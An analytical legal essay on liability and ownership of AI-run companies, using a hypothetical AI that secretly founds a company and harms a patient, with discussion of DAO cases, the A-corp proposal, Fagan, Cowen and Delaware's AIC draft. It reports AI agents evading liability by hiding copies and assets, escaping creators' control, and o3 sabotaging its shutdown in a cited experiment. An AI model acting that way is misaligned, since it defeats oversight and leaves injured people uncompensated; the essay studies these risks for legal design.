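Treating several companies as one business doesn't require a human owner, so it could be useful against an AI agent that spreads its money among them. LoPucki thinks it works less well against AI-run companies. A court has a reason to disregard the boundaries between companies that one person controls, but each copy of an AI agent can run its own company. The copies may not need to communicate, since each can predict what the others will do by examining its own code. A court could still reasonably treat control by identical copies as common control, especially if money moved between the companies. The patient would have to prove that the copies were identical, which might be hard if the AI agent had deleted some of them.

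Successor liability deals with a business that moves to a new company. A company that buys another's assets doesn't normally take on its debts, but American courts recognise four common exceptions:

- The buyer agreed to take on the debts.
- The sale was a merger in all but name.
- The buyer is merely a continuation of the seller.
- The parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors.

Courts decide whether the buyer is a continuation of the seller by looking at whether the two companies have the same owners and managers and whether the seller closed down after the sale. California and a few other states may also hold a buyer liable for the seller's defective products if the buyer keeps making the same product line.

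Suppose Orphan AI transfers the diagnostic business to Orphan Two, Inc. and dissolves the original company. The patient could argue that the transfer cheated creditors, or rely on the product-line rule where it applies. It would be harder to argue that Orphan Two is a continuation of the original company, because neither has human owners or managers to compare. If Orphan AI sells nothing and spends the money on computing, the patient has no successor to sue.

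Both doctrines therefore require someone other than the company who has assets. Orphan, Inc. has no owner. The patient could ask a court to treat Parent as the owner, but ownership alone isn't a ground for piercing the veil. Nobody at Parent knew about the company, so Parent didn't decide how much capital it should have, mix its accounts with Parent's or use it to deceive anyone. The patient would have a much stronger case against the named owner of an AI-run LLC who withdrew its profits every month and left it unable to pay.

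A dishonest creator could try to leave the AI-run company without an owner. In LoPucki's version, the creator sets it up through another company, which gives up any ownership rights and then dissolves. LoPucki suggests that this would also protect the creator from liability for failing to control the AI afterwards. This may not work in every case, since the creator may still be liable for its own carelessness or fraud before it gave up control.

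German law, which LoPucki quotes, offers a different remedy. Shareholders who knowingly or with gross negligence let a person who is ineligible to be a director run the company must compensate the company for the resulting damage. This compensation would add to the assets available to victims. It is uncertain whether a court would apply the rule to software, because software isn't a person.

### Two cases about organisations without a company

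Two American cases show what can happen when a business has no valid company form. Both concern a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on what the group does, while programs on a blockchain carry out some of the decisions. Many DAOs have never registered as a company.

The first case is about Ooki DAO, which ran an online trading platform that its founders had previously run through an LLC called bZeroX. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO in 2022 for offering trades with borrowed money outside a registered exchange and ignoring rules against money laundering.

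The DAO didn't defend itself. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto firm Grayscale, explained that anyone who appeared in court for the DAO would identify themselves as a member and might become personally liable. Outside groups filed arguments about whether the CFTC had properly notified the DAO of the lawsuit. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, the court held that the notice was proper because the CFTC had alleged enough to show that the DAO was an unincorporated association under California law, which is a group of people with a common purpose that others can sue under the group's name.

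In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the DAO to pay $643,542. The CFTC (2023) reported that the court also banned the DAO from trading and ordered the DAO and any firm hosting its website to take the site down. The court held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and could therefore violate the Act. In a separate administrative order, the CFTC found the founders liable for the DAO's debts from these violations because they were members of the DAO, and also liable for controlling bZeroX.

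The judgment is a weaker precedent than it looks because nobody argued the DAO's side of the main case. The order to web hosts may be more useful than the fine. A host can take down a website even if nobody at the DAO cooperates, and a court could use the same method against an AI-run company that rents its servers.

In the second case, Andrew Samuels sued Lido DAO and four investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures, for selling unregistered securities. Lido provides a service for people who commit cryptocurrency to running the Ethereum network in return for a reward. Samuels had made a small investment. He states in his *Amended Complaint* (2024) that he bought about 132 Lido DAO tokens on the exchange Gemini in April and May 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. Goldman notes in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership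 for Liability Purposes* that the DAO had raised its first money mainly by selling tokens to the first three firms.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) describes another case in which no one quite appeared as the defendant. A company called Dolphin CL, LLC asked the court to dismiss the case, claiming to appear only "with respect" to Lido DAO. The court had to decide whether Lido could be sued as a general partnership. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to be. Partners have no limited liability, so each can owe the business's debts in full.

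The court ruled on 18 November 2024 that Samuels had alleged enough to show that Lido was a partnership. The judge described it as "an entity run by people" and pointed to its votes, its treasury and its more than 70 employees. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that the firms that had meaningfully participated in running Lido might be liable as general partners. The court dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* warns that other active token holders might be liable for the whole debt. It adds that another federal court in California ruled similarly on bZx DAO in 2023.

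The Lido ruling came before the court heard any evidence, so it only let Samuels continue his case and didn't award him any money. Duane Morris' *Key Crypto Class Action Trends* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the court found there was no longer a right to move the dispute to private arbitration, because the request came after many months of litigation.

In both cases, the people involved were more exposed because there was no registered company. If a court refused to recognise Orphan, Inc., it would probably look for people to hold liable too. A partnership needs at least two partners, so if Parent is the only candidate, the business would be Parent's own, and Parent would owe everything. Parent would reply that it did even less than Robot Ventures, which had at least invested. The patient would answer that Parent's own software ran the business.

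The cases are less useful if no people are involved. Lido had voters and employees, and Ooki had founders, but a copy of Orphan AI running on rented servers has none of these.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a type of company designed for AI agents, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. It would be a legal person like any other company, owned by humans and run by AI agents.

They designed it to identify which AI caused a harm. In their example about a slow home internet connection, the logs show that a "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running that agent, and some of the other AI agents no longer exist.

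Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity links an AI agent's act to the human who may have to answer for it, much as a bank's identity check links an account to a customer. Thick identity singles out the AI agent itself, which they define by its goals. Copies of several models may therefore count as one AI agent if they work towards the same goals, and two copies of the same model may count as two if their goals conflict.

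They explain why goals matter with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Similarly, a fine deters an AI agent only if it takes away something the agent needs for its goals.

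An A-corp's owners would have to identify themselves when they formed it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. A national registry would give each A-corp a unique number and list its owners and public keys, which others use to check its digital signatures.

The A-corp's secret key allows an AI agent to act for it. An AI manager with the full key could spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. It could also give other AI agents limited permissions, which the paper calls tokens. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each signature against the registry in a fraction of a second. Web browsers already use similar technology to check that a website is genuine.

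Suppose Orphan, Inc. were an A-corp:

1. Orphan AI could not register it without naming a human owner, so somebody at Parent might have to approve it.
2. The registry would list that owner, and Orphan AI would receive the key.
3. Orphan AI would sign each sale to a hospital with the key.
4. The patient's lawyer would get the A-corp's number from the hospital's contract and use the registry to find the owner.

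This would solve much of the patient's problem of finding someone to sue. The A-corp also couldn't argue, as employers sometimes can about employees, that one of its AI agents had acted outside its job, because anything signed with the A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's own act.

Signatures work less well for accidents. Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate an A-corp has legally done nothing, but software doesn't sign anything when it misreads a patient's scan. The patient can rely on the signed sale to the hospital, while somebody injured by an AI-run drone may find no signature. An AI agent that wanted to avoid responsibility could also choose not to use its key.

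Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't be enough. Accident victims can't check whom they are dealing with beforehand, some AI agents will lie, and some of their customers will prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. That could help the patient considerably, because a hospital that bought software from an unregistered seller probably has money and insurance. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance and healthcare, which would still include Orphan, Inc.

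### How much the owners would pay

The owners of an A-corp would have limited liability by default, for which Arbel and colleagues give two reasons. First, owners would still lose whatever they had invested, and they could still be personally liable under existing rules, for example if they were negligent or ordered the wrongdoing. Second, limited liability would encourage people to register, since an unregistered business offers no such protection. The DAO cases support the second reason by showing what people risk without a company form.

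But an A-corp can be judgment-proof, like any other company. If it has $2 million and causes a $10 million injury, the registry helps the patient find the owner but doesn't entitle her to the other $8 million. Arbel and colleagues expect customers to refuse to do important business with A-corps that couldn't cover the damage. They don't propose a fixed minimum of capital or insurance, which would protect the patient more directly.

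They are open to making owners pay more. They want courts to be quick to pierce the corporate veil when owners abuse the ease of creating new companies. If veil-piercing and wider vicarious liability both proved too weak, they would accept A-corps whose owners have unlimited liability. They are reluctant to start there, partly because they doubt that strict liability deters harm no human could practicably have prevented.

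### Whether losing money would deter an AI agent

The most original part of the proposal is Arbel and colleagues' "resource constraint thesis", a theory about how to deter the AI agent itself. Whatever its goal, an AI agent needs money and computing, and without computing it can't run. If it keeps these resources in an A-corp, a court can take them away. An AI agent that understands this will avoid acts likely to lead to damages, even if it cares nothing about the law.

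They think the same pressure would sort AI agents into groups with shared goals. An AI manager that gave full access to an AI agent with different goals might lose everything, so it would start with narrow permissions and expand them as trust grew. In one example, one copy of Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, while another wants to book one to Copenhagen. The first controls the money, so it might only let the second research taxis to the airport. Managers that chose badly would run out of money, and the surviving A-corps would be those whose AI agents worked together.

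The theory requires AI agents to notice what helps or hinders their goals and to change their plans accordingly, but it doesn't require them to have feelings. To support this, Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and watch how language models respond. The simulation is reasonable evidence that models take clearly presented penalties into account, but much weaker evidence about an AI agent that runs a business for months and has to work out for itself how likely a lawsuit is.

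Even a perfectly rational AI agent would not always take enough care. In the invented example, an A-corp would need $5 million in assets before testing was worth the cost. If only half of injured patients sued successfully, it would need $10 million, and if fewer than half did, no amount of assets would be enough.

The human owner can make this worse. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take all of an A-corp's money as dividends and close it down. An AI agent that expected this would have little reason to protect the money. The payout would also hurt the patient, because her compensation comes from the same fund that is supposed to deter the AI agent. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might let the AI agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

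An AI agent might also keep resources elsewhere, such as in a crypto wallet or a foreign company. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI agent outside the system would struggle to buy computing, because sellers would prefer customers they can sue. They compare a stolen copy of a model with no computing to "DNA in a test tube". They also propose that large countries require registration for access to their markets and computing, which should make hiding harder. An AI agent that pays in advance could still get computing, since a seller who already has the money doesn't need to sue.

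LoPucki's more basic objection is that people who run a criminal company risk prison and the disapproval of their friends and families, while software risks only the resources it uses. If it tries to preserve itself at all, it does so only to achieve some other goal. LoPucki cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's example of an AI built to make widgets, whose best strategy might be to set up a factory and then destroy itself. Seizing the AI's assets after that would achieve nothing.

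Arbel and colleagues have a good answer for AI agents with goals that never end, because an agent that must keep making money will still need resources next year, whether or not it values its own survival. Their answer is weaker when the agent can finish its task before a court reaches a judgment, which may take years.

LoPucki's objection is also limited to an AI's goals. LoPucki writes that nothing can deter an AI from its goals, "as distinguished from particular means of achieving them". The law can help the patient without changing Orphan AI's goal of making a profit. It only has to make selling untested software less profitable than selling tested software, and a threat to Orphan AI's assets could do that. The threat is much less useful against an AI agent given the goal of hurting people, because no safe way of achieving that goal exists.

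What an AI agent regards as its own loss also matters. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Several models resisted more often when told that no other copy existed. An AI agent that is satisfied as long as some copy of it continues might not care much if a court bankrupts one company. Arbel and colleagues reply that the A-corp works whether or not AI agents care about their copies, if the copies belong to the same A-corp. But an AI agent with something to hide has a good reason to put its copies in different A-corps.

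Taking resources away could encourage some kinds of harm, since the *Claude Coke* experiments found that financial pressure can change an AI agent's choices. An A-corp that expects to lose a lawsuit for more than its assets are worth may take larger risks because it has nothing more to lose.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects more generally to company status for AI, warning that it would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the inventors of the A-corp, replies that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration gives the law names to look up and assets to seize. This is a fair answer for AI agents that register, but a weaker one for an A-corp that obeys the law until it is rich enough to resist it. Arbel and colleagues think other A-corps would help to stop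 it because they benefit from a stable legal order, but there is little evidence for that prediction so far.

### A human-controlled company above the AI-run one

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes a two-company structure under existing European law. An AI runs the operating company, which owns assets and makes contracts. A human controls the holding company, which owns the operating company and can veto its decisions or shut it down. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus, where a company can serve as another company's director.

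The human in this structure has much more power than an A-corp's owner needs to have. The operating company would publish quarterly reports and undergo an annual audit, and the holding company would take over if the operating company broke the law. These rules would make it hard for the AI to run a secret business like Orphan, Inc. inside the structure, though they wouldn't stop it from starting one outside.

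Brensing describes the holding company as the "bearer of ultimate legal liability", which would give the patient a second company to sue. But he also relies on veil piercing to move liability upwards, which she would not need if the holding company had already agreed to pay. A written guarantee from the holding company would make that obligation clear. Even then, she could collect only what the holding company owned, and Brensing sets no minimum for its assets. The operating company must also spend half of its net profits on research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities, so only the other half would build up to pay claims like hers.

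## Who owns the company and its profits

If Orphan, Inc. has $2 million in the bank and owes the patient $10 million, she will want all $2 million. Parent may want it all too once it learns that its software earned the money. Fagan's article is mainly about who owns that money, and his answer depends on whether anyone can trace the AI to its creator.

### What Parent can claim

When the AI is traceable, Fagan argues that the inventions Orphan, Inc. uses are Parent's intellectual property, so Parent can recover the value of that use. A court might also order Orphan, Inc. to stop using them. Because the diagnostic software depends completely on the inventions, Fagan concludes that essentially all of the software's value belongs to Parent.

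Parent has no patents on the inventions and may be unable to get any, because a patent requires a human inventor and no human seems to have worked on them. It could instead sue over trade secrets and ask for the profits Orphan, Inc. made from those secrets. But it would have to show that it took reasonable steps to protect secrets it didn't know it had, perhaps by showing that its servers were password-protected.

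Fagan assigns everything else to Parent by accession, the property rule that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected with. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest on a deposit belongs to the owner of the deposit, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

Fagan thinks the obvious comparison between a calf and something an AI creates is a poor one, because newborn animals need their mothers, whereas a new AI can work independently from the start, far from its creator. This difference seems less important than he suggests, because a calf still belongs to the farmer after it is weaned.

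Fagan finds the analogy to mixed goods more helpful. If one person makes wine from another's grapes, the wine can go to whoever contributed the more valuable part. Orphan AI did the searching and selling, and Parent supplied Orphan AI. Fagan ranks Parent's contribution higher because Orphan AI could have done nothing without it.

That doesn't show which contribution was worth more, since wine needs a winemaker as well as grapes. If Parent had rented its model, the same reasoning might give Parent's profits to the model's developer, because Orphan AI would depend just as completely on the model. Parent can argue more simply that the rule on mixed goods is for inputs with two owners, and that Orphan AI is Parent's property, so its work was Parent's too.

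Fagan also quotes a passage from the philosopher David Hume that supports the opposite conclusion. Hume listed reasons why one part of a combined object might count as more important, such as its value or durability. The last reason is that "its existence is more separate and independent". By that reasoning, the output of an AI that runs its own company might belong to the company.

What counts as a close connection also depends on social norms, which can change. Internet domain names once went to whoever registered them first. Speculators then bought names that matched famous trademarks, and courts and Congress gave the trademark owners priority. No comparable norm exists yet for AI that creates companies, so Fagan uses economics to choose between the two answers.

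### The incentive argument

Parent would run the same code as Orphan, Inc. and sell through the same channels, so neither would make better use of the software. Fagan therefore asks which rule would encourage more investment. If Parent couldn't keep what Orphan AI earned, it would spend less on developing such tools, and some useful inventions would go undiscovered. He would give Parent all of the profits because splitting them only divides existing wealth, while full ownership may create more.

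This argument assumes that Parent expects the profits. If Parent never imagined that Orphan AI would found a company, the company's profits can't have influenced Parent's decision to build Orphan AI. The argument works better for later creators, who would know about Orphan, Inc. and could hope for similar profits. They would also have a reason to give their AIs vague orders and see what happened, unless they expected to pay for any harm as well.

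Fagan applies similar reasoning to losses. In a footnote, he supposes that an AI is worth 100 to its creator and costs 91 to build. A creator who sees a 10% chance of losing it values it at

0.9 × 100 = 90

which is less than 91, so the creator doesn't build it. A creator who sees no chance of loss expects to gain 9 and goes ahead. Fagan concludes that a truly accidental loss doesn't discourage creation, because the creator didn't expect it. The law can then give the lost AI to somebody else without reducing investment.

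But creators learn from each other's accidents. With Fagan's numbers, a creator builds an AI only if it thinks the chance of losing it is below 9%. At a 10% chance, society might still benefit from the AI, because a lost AI can be just as useful to whoever finds it. If somebody always finds it, at a cost of 20, the expected gain to society is 100 − 91 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. A rule that gives a lost AI to its finder would then stop a worthwhile project.

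Creators can often avoid this problem by labelling their AI. If a label costs 1 and removes the risk of loss, the creator expects to gain 8 and builds the AI. Fagan's rule therefore gives creators who want to be found a good reason to keep their AI traceable.

### When nobody can trace the AI

For most untraceable AI, Fagan prefers first possession, under which an ownerless thing belongs to whoever first takes control of it. Hunters acquire wild animals this way. For encrypted software, he suggests treating decrypted access as control because it is easy to verify. He thinks the law should assign an owner quickly, since that owner can sell the AI to someone who would use it better. The main drawback is that several people may spend money trying to claim the same AI.

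He makes an exception for private servers. If an unlabelled AI is found on a server that only one firm can access, he would give the AI to that firm by accession. He would not give Amazon an AI that moved to its cloud, because Amazon did nothing to attract it and has no special reason to improve it.

A creator might still own an escaped AI if it recovers the AI quickly. Fagan compares the AI to a captured wild animal, which still belongs to its captor if it escapes and is soon recaptured. An AI that stays out of its creator's control for long would probably count as ownerless again.

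When capturing an AI costs more than the AI is worth to the captor, Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty. Suppose capture costs 50, the AI is worth 20 to the captor, and it will cause 100 in harm if nobody stops it. A bounty just above 30 would be enough to attract a captor, and society would gain 70 (100 + 20 − 50), before the cost of running the scheme. If the AI is malicious, the bounty could also go to someone who destroys it.

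Fagan sees no advantage in declaring the government the owner of all such AI, because legal title wouldn't give it control and, without competitors, it would have little reason to act quickly. The argument is strong for hidden software but weak for bank accounts, since a bank can hand over money without anyone finding the code. American states already take custody of accounts that appear abandoned, usually after several years without activity.

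Obtaining the code also doesn't necessarily transfer ownership of the company. Someone who decrypts Orphan AI gets the software and perhaps the key to a crypto wallet, but Orphan, Inc. would still own its bank account and hospital contracts. A bank would require more than a copy of the code before it accepted a new owner.

### Cowen's tax argument

Cowen worries that people will disown AI on purpose. In the 2023 column that Advisor Perspectives republished, he imagines someone who invests in AIs, tells them to do his bidding, gives up ownership and lets them run much of his business and life. The investor deducts the investment as a business expense and then receives the AIs' services untaxed. Cowen adds that progress in alignment, which aims to make AI do what people want, makes the problem worse, because an AI is safer to disown when it obeys reliably.

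Suppose an AI earns $100,000 a year from customers and its owner pays tax at 30%. He has $70,000 left to spend on household help. If he disowns the AI and it spends the full $100,000 on help for him, he is $30,000 better off.

The tax saving comes entirely from the customers' payments. People don't normally owe tax on work that their own machines do for them, so disowning an AI that only runs the household would save no tax. A firm that would have spent the money on deductible business costs wouldn't gain much either.

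Courts might not accept the arrangement, since American law has long taxed people on income they earn but direct to someone else. Finding and valuing the benefits is harder. Cowen considered a tax on whatever people receive from AIs, but thought it beyond the IRS's current abilities. He also considered taxing AI labour directly, though an AI might then move to a country with lower rates.

Fagan replies that property law can provide an owner to tax. A traceable AI belongs to its creator under the doctrine of accession, even if the creator has renounced it. If the AI is untraceable, somebody else can become its owner by capturing it, and pay the tax. He adds that taxing the AI itself wouldn't solve the problem, because it could hide its income in other, untraceable AIs.

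The risk of capture should discourage some creators from disowning their AI. In the example, disowning pays only if the chance of losing the AI is below 30%, because the creator gives up a guaranteed $70,000 for a chance at $100,000. The risk may be lower than that for an encrypted program hidden among thousands of cloud customers.

A creator who has secretly kept the key is safer still. If the company belongs to whoever first gains decrypted access, this creator can receive untaxed services for years, then use the key to claim ownership when a rival gets close. Fagan would need an exception for creators who hid their connection, but a court could apply it only with evidence of origin that those creators had removed.

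Cowen's later paper with Pearson, *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (August 2026), considers requiring AI agents with no traceable owner to hold assets that a court could seize. Computing providers and other businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Cowen and Pearson present this as a thought experiment and accept that it would mostly cover agents that were already fairly law-abiding.

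In *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel suggests that computing and payment firms collect a small fee on each of an AI agent's transactions. The fee is meant to make high-volume abuse unprofitable, much as charging a penny per email would deter spam. It would also raise money from AI with no known owner, which partly answers Cowen's original question. But it would be a crude substitute for income tax, since an agent would pay it even when losing money.

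### Whether the debts come with the profits

Fagan wants owners to bear liabilities as well as take profits, but he describes Parent as owning both Orphan, Inc. and its "outputs", which are different things. The table shows what happens to the company's $2 million and the patient's $10 million claim under three views of what Parent owns, assuming the patient has no separate claim against Parent.

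| What Parent owns | Patient receives | Result for Parent |
|---|---|---|
| The profits themselves | Nothing | Keeps $2 million |
| The company | $2 million | Gets nothing, because creditors come before owners |
| The business, with no separate company | $10 million | Loses the $2 million and pays another $8 million |

Parent's claim over the inventions could reduce the patient's share even if Parent owns only the company. If the company went bankrupt, ordinary creditors would normally share its money in proportion to their claims. If a court valued Parent's claim at $2 million, the patient would get about $1.67 million and Parent about $330,000. Parent could get more by arguing that the money never belonged to the company because it came from property taken from Parent. A judge might be reluctant to put Parent ahead of a patient harmed by Parent's own software.

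The law of agency offers a fairer rule, called ratification. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act can become bound by it, and can't adopt only the profitable part. The rule doesn't apply directly, because Orphan AI isn't an agent in law and Orphan, Inc. never claimed to act for Parent. But a court could reasonably apply the same idea and hold that if Parent claims the profits, knowing how the business made them, it also takes on the business's debts.

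Parent would then stay silent whenever the debts were larger, as they are here. If creators can wait for the results before they claim an AI, they have an incentive to take excessive risks. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of earning $1 million and a 50% chance of causing $3 million of harm. On average, it does $1 million more harm than good. But a creator who can claim the AI only if it succeeds expects to gain $500,000, before the cost of building it.

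Claiming an AI carries some risk for its creator, because the evidence needed to prove the connection, such as matching code, may also link the creator to another AI that did harm. A stricter rule would let creators claim only AIs they had registered before release. That would stop them from waiting to see which AIs made money, though victims of an unregistered AI would still have to trace it to its creator.

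Deciding what a captor owes raises a similar difficulty. If captors had to pay all of an AI's past debts, few would capture one with an unknown history, but if they had to pay none, a creator could ask a friend to capture the AI and erase its debts. Cowen and Pearson describe a useful compromise from maritime law, which they take from the economist Shruti Rajagopalan. A court can seize and sell a ship to pay the people it injured, even if nobody knows who owns it. If courts treated AI the same way, victims would have first claim on its value, and the captor could receive a reward and whatever was left. The patient would still go unpaid if the AI had nothing worth selling.

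### Break-ins and staged losses

Capturing an AI in the cloud usually means entering somebody's account, and doing so without permission is generally a crime under American law. Fagan notes this and suggests changing the law to allow the capture of untraceable AI. But a captor may not know whether an AI is untraceable until after breaking in. Thieves could also enter an ordinary firm's account, remove the labels from its AI and claim to have found it.

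Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reports that a man being prosecuted in New York for hacking the exchange Uranium Finance argued that he had done nothing malicious with its code. Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports that prosecutors called his use of software bugs theft, while his lawyer disputed whether they could show who was at the keyboard. The exchange wasn't an ownerless AI, but a rule that let finders keep such an AI's assets would give people accused of similar conduct another defence.

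A safer system would require a court order before anyone entered an account. The hunter would present evidence that the AI had no traceable owner, and the cloud provider would isolate the AI while the court advertised for claimants. This would take longer than Fagan's race, so courts would need an emergency procedure for AIs that were causing harm.

Bounties also reward creators who only pretend to lose control of their AI. A creator who knows where the AI is and has its encryption key can capture it more easily than an honest hunter, who has to find it and break the encryption. If an AI costs 10 to build and the bounty is 31, the creator can release it anonymously, have a friend capture it and share a profit of 21. Any bounty large enough to attract honest hunters is likely to attract such creators too. Paying only for AIs that independent victims had reported would help, but a dishonest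 creator might then arrange for the AI to harm someone so that it qualified.

### The Tornado Cash case

First possession works only if somebody can take possession. An American appeals court considered software that nobody could take possession of in a case about Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. A user deposits a fixed amount into a shared pool and later uses a secret password to withdraw the same amount to a different address. When the pool has many users, outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits.

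Tornado Cash's developers could originally change its pool programs. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed this power, and since then nobody has been able to alter or delete the programs. North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money. In 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted it, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it.

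Six users sued. The main sanctions statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. On 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them. Ownership requires some control, including the power to exclude others, and no one could stop anybody from using the pools. Even under the sanctions, the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money.

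Willett rejected the lower court's comparison of the programs to a vending machine because a vending machine's owner can restock, unplug or destroy it. He also rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were contracts or services, which its regulations count as property. A contract needs at least two parties, and the programs had no operator to be the second party. He considered the programs tools for providing a service rather than services themselves.

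If other courts adopted this view of property more generally, neither accession nor first possession could give such code an owner, and a bounty for capturing it would be useless. But the court was interpreting one sanctions statute. It didn't decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the government could sanction, or whether Tornado Cash had an interest in the programs. It also distinguished such code from programs that somebody could still change.

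Orphan AI is much more like the vending machine. It runs on servers that somebody can switch off, and anyone with access can copy or change it. Programs on Ethereum are far too limited to run a modern AI model, but an AI agent could use such a program to collect and distribute money. If nobody could change that program, someone who captured the agent might still not control the payments.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist before the lower court had entered a new judgment, and notified that court on 21 March (Treasury Department, *Notice*, 2025). Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the department attributed the removal to a review of "novel legal and policy issues". The department then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. DL News reports that Van Loon objected and asked for a judgment anyway.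 On 28 April the judge ruled for the users and barred the government from enforcing the designation, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025).

The people behind the software fared worse. Willett's opinion notes that American prosecutors had charged two of the developers with money laundering and that Dutch authorities had arrested a third. In its delisting notice, OFAC (2025) also updated one person's blacklist entry and kept their property blocked.

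## Company forms for AI proposed in Delaware and Argentina, and laws against them

Fagan's February 2026 article assumed that lawmakers would allow companies with no human owner or manager, since Orphan, Inc. could not exist otherwise. In May, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill that came close to allowing such companies, and by June a Delaware committee had a more cautious draft. Other American states have instead passed statutes that deny AI legal personhood.

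### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's plan began with the General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), a resolution that the governor signed that July. It directed the state's AI Commission to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents, a supervised trial in which firms can get exemptions from particular rules.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the resulting form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AI agent manages it from day to day and must log its activities. Its single member, a person or another company, must keep it adequately funded. A committee decides which AICs to admit, and officials can suspend one or seek its dissolution. AICs may not be banks, and the programme ends after 30 months. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail and that autonomous businesses would otherwise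 move offshore, where no court could reach them.

John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez both have an interest in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership that is developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the admission committee. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that she told the AI Commission a new form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

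The Delaware General Assembly's draft law, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. It would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax of $1,000 a year for each AIC.

Under the draft, a firm would go through four steps:

1. A company organised in Delaware applies. It describes the business, the risks to outsiders and the rules it wants to escape, and swears that it is technically able to terminate its AI agent.
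2. The committee, with ten voting members including the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, normally decides within 30 days. Any regulator can refuse an exemption from its own rules.
3. The applicant signs the AIC's founding certificate under penalty of perjury and becomes its member. The certificate must describe the AIC's purpose in reasonable detail.
4. The AIC has 24 months to test the business.

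An AIC can have any lawful purpose except banking. The principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, conceded when asked that an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, but said he didn't believe any company would do it.

The draft closes the gap that Bayern found in ordinary LLC law. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change that rule. One AIC also can't be a member of another, so two of them can't own each other. A founder might still try to make an ordinary memberless LLC the AIC's member, but that LLC would have to name a living human as its representative, and the committee would review the application.

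Before dealing with a customer, an AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member has limited liability, that Delaware doesn't endorse the business, when the test will end and where to complain. These disclosures go only to a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. AICs could therefore sell only to organisations. If a hospital bought diagnostic software from an AIC, only the hospital would receive the disclosures, not the patients whose scans the software read.

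Her lawsuit might also end up in the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. The draft gives that court exclusive jurisdiction over disputes "arising out of or in connection with" an AIC's transactions. The patient could argue that she was never part of the transaction, but the AIC would reply that her injury is connected with the sale to the hospital.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that officials can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC. The draft goes further and also lets the Secretary of State order dissolution directly, on reasonable grounds to believe that the member has broken the rules or that the business has acted outside its approved purpose. The member can appeal to the committee but not to a court. A creditor can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that is underfunded or acting outside its purpose.

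### When Delaware's member has to pay

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that firms would enter the sandbox to get a liability shield. The shield depends on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". Two parts of the test are arithmetical:

A > L + M and C ≥ M

Here A is the AIC's total assets, L is its liabilities including contingent ones, C is its cash and similar holdings, and M is a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. The AIC must also be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its kind of business.

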